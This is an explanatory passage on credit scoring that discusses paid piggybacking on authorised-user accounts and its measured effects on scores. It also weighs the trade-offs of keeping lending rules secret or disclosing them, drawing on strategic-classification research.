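Information from a credit bureau is harder to fake than an income the applicant types in, but people can buy some of it. An authorised user may use another person's credit card without being liable for the debt, and the card's history can appear on the user's own credit file. Some companies therefore charge people to become authorised users on strangers' accounts, a practice known as piggybacking.

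*Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) estimated how much an added account would raise people's scores. On the Federal Reserve's scale, which differs from FICO's, the estimated gain was about 7 points for people with the very lowest scores, about 10 for those starting at around 4 to 6, and 9 for those starting at around 10.

More recent figures cover young people, many of whom get authorised-user status from their parents at no charge. Money reports a study in which authorised users' scores rose by 22 to 42 points, depending on how long they had held the status. About 16% of 21-year-olds were authorised users, nearly twice the share in 2010.

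Suppose the example lender's usual applicant owes $8,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit, then pays to join a stranger's card with a $20,000 limit and a $1,000 balance. If the bureau counts both cards, credit use falls from 0.8 to 0.3 and the score rises from 0.119 to 0.378. The income needed for approval falls from $80,000 to $50,000, although the applicant's own debts and income haven't changed.

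Scoring firms can't ignore these accounts. Avery and colleagues explain that Regulation B requires lenders to consider accounts on which a person is an authorised user through their spouse. Card companies generally report every authorised user without saying which ones are spouses of the account holder, so scoring firms have to treat spouses and strangers the same way.

The firms seem to have responded by counting such accounts for less. Microblink has an interest in selling identity checks, and its *Credit Piggybacking* describes the discount as "partial and inconsistent across models". It adds that fraudsters use purchased accounts to make a synthetic identity look, within one reporting cycle, as if it had a decade of good borrowing. It suggests treating an account shared with an unrelated person as a warning sign, separately from its effect on the score. Experian's *What Is Piggybacking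 Credit?* warns consumers against paid services and notes that some card companies don't report authorised users at all.

Keeping the scoring formula secret does little to prevent this trade, because buyers only need to know that a long, clean history helps. Canner, Brevoort and Avery (2013), in *Credit Where None Is Due?*, note that the practice may get people credit they wouldn't otherwise have qualified for.

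### Who loses from secrecy and who from disclosure

Secrecy is hardest on honest applicants whose data are wrong. If a bureau reports that the usual applicant has used 0.8 of the credit limit when the true figure is 0.1, the example lender refuses someone it should approve. An applicant who sees the reason "too much of the credit limit in use" knows to check the credit file, while one who gets no reason may try to earn more money instead. US law prevents the worst of this harm by requiring lenders to give reasons.

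Secrecy also favours people with well-informed friends or advisers. In one version of the Prosper simulation, applicants learned the rule from their contacts on the site. One user would have got a loan by telling the truth, but nearly all her contacts had failed to get one, so she misjudged the rule, changed her entries and was refused. For another, the changes needed for approval were worth making, but she had so few contacts that she wrongly thought they weren't. A fraudster with 30 SIM cards doesn't need contacts, because he can open many accounts and use them to test the rule.

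Disclosure also does harm. The lender makes more bad loans, and it may pass the cost on to other borrowers. If it raises its cut-off instead, people who won't exaggerate lose out to those who will. The damage can be large. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study of a Colombian welfare programme whose eligibility formula became known to local officials. The resulting manipulation was worth 7% of the country's health and social security budget.

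Disclosure mainly benefits honest borrowers by helping them improve, but neither the Prosper simulations nor the Kenyan experiment measures this benefit. Both treat a person's true creditworthiness as fixed and every change as gaming. A lender that publishes its reasons may therefore gain good customers whom these studies leave out, such as people who pay off a card.

### Telling applicants part of the rule

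Firms can also disclose part of the rule. Faithful Defense does this by adding conditions to a true reason. Recent theoretical work studies the more general question of how much a firm should reveal.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study a firm that keeps changing its rule. People can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones. The researchers show that hiding the current rule can make the firm's decisions worse. If the example lender moved weight from income to credit use, applicants might go on inflating their incomes for months, and the lender would have to account for habits its old rules had created.

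*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) starts from the concern that full disclosure isn't always best for the firm. In its model, the firm chooses its real rule together with a deliberately ambiguous public version, using the ambiguity to steer how people respond.

The example lender could tell the usual applicant that the income needed is somewhere between $70,000 and $110,000. To be certain of approval, a dishonest borrower would have to add $70,000 to their stated income, at a cost of $1,750, which is more than the loan is worth. One willing to gamble could still claim $80,000 and succeed. In Björkegren and colleagues' model, uncertainty likewise discourages gaming only among people who dislike risk. The range would also be less useful to an honest applicant earning $85,000, who couldn't tell whether applying was worth a hard search on their credit file.

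A firm could also release information about its rule gradually, as in a model described in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of the field. In the model, everyone starts with the same rough idea of the rule, and the firm reveals enough for qualified people to pass but too little for unqualified people to game it. A lender would find this difficult if applicants shared what they were told, because later applicants could learn everything the lender had told earlier ones.
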